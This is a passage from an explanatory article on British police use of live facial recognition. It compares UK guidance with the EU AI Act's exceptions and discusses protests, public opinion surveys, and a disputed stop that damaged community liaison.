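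The "wanted people" test would probably do little to restrict scanning of large crowds. Even London's football operations in 2026 led to a few arrests, so an officer could honestly believe that almost any big event will include someone police want. Much will depend on how the law defines proportionate use, which Webster listed among the details still missing. As of 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament.

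Protest is the most disputed setting for live facial recognition (LFR). Liberty says police should never use facial recognition at protests. In January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have paused LFR at protests until Parliament approved a statutory code. Four months later, the Met used LFR in a protest operation with no such code in place.

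### The European Union's limits

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 starts from a ban. Since February 2025, police in member states have not been allowed to use real-time remote biometric identification, which includes LFR, in public places except for three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
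- to find suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list, which must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in urgent cases. In Britain a senior police officer gives that approval. The British guidance also allows police to scan a football crowd just to enforce banning orders, which police in an EU country could not do.

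However, the software still checks every passing face, even though the exceptions limit when police may scan and whom they may look for. The Act also has looser rules for searching recorded footage, which may worry protesters more. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warned Britain against copying the Act, whose safeguards it called "at best vague and at worst circumventable".

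### Lawful but still resented

Whether police have clear enough rules and have followed them is a question for a court, but people in a crowd judge whether the police are treating them fairly. They may not have heard of a court's ruling, or may disagree with it. In Radburn's experiment, people judged the same police charge differently depending on whom they thought the police were charging, and a ruling doesn't change which side someone is on.

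In a Deltapoll survey from July 2026, three months after the Met's victory, more people opposed than supported the current use of facial recognition in high streets and town centres, according to Liberty, which campaigns against it. The survey also found that 41% thought police should use it only once laws are in place, which suggests that legislation could win over some doubters.

Ullrich's findings on German protesters give a similar reason for optimism. The protesters were most scandalised by the sense that the law did not justify the filming. A clear law might remove that complaint, as long as protesters regard it as fair.

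Thompson's case shows how a stop can harm liaison even when the wider policy is lawful. He volunteers with Street Fathers, which tries to keep young people in London away from violence, and he said the stop left him angry and distressed. Police need the goodwill of people like him to talk to a community before a tense event, and their win in court did not repair that relationship. An apology or a change in how officers handle doubtful matches might do more, and a liaison officer could help to arrange either.
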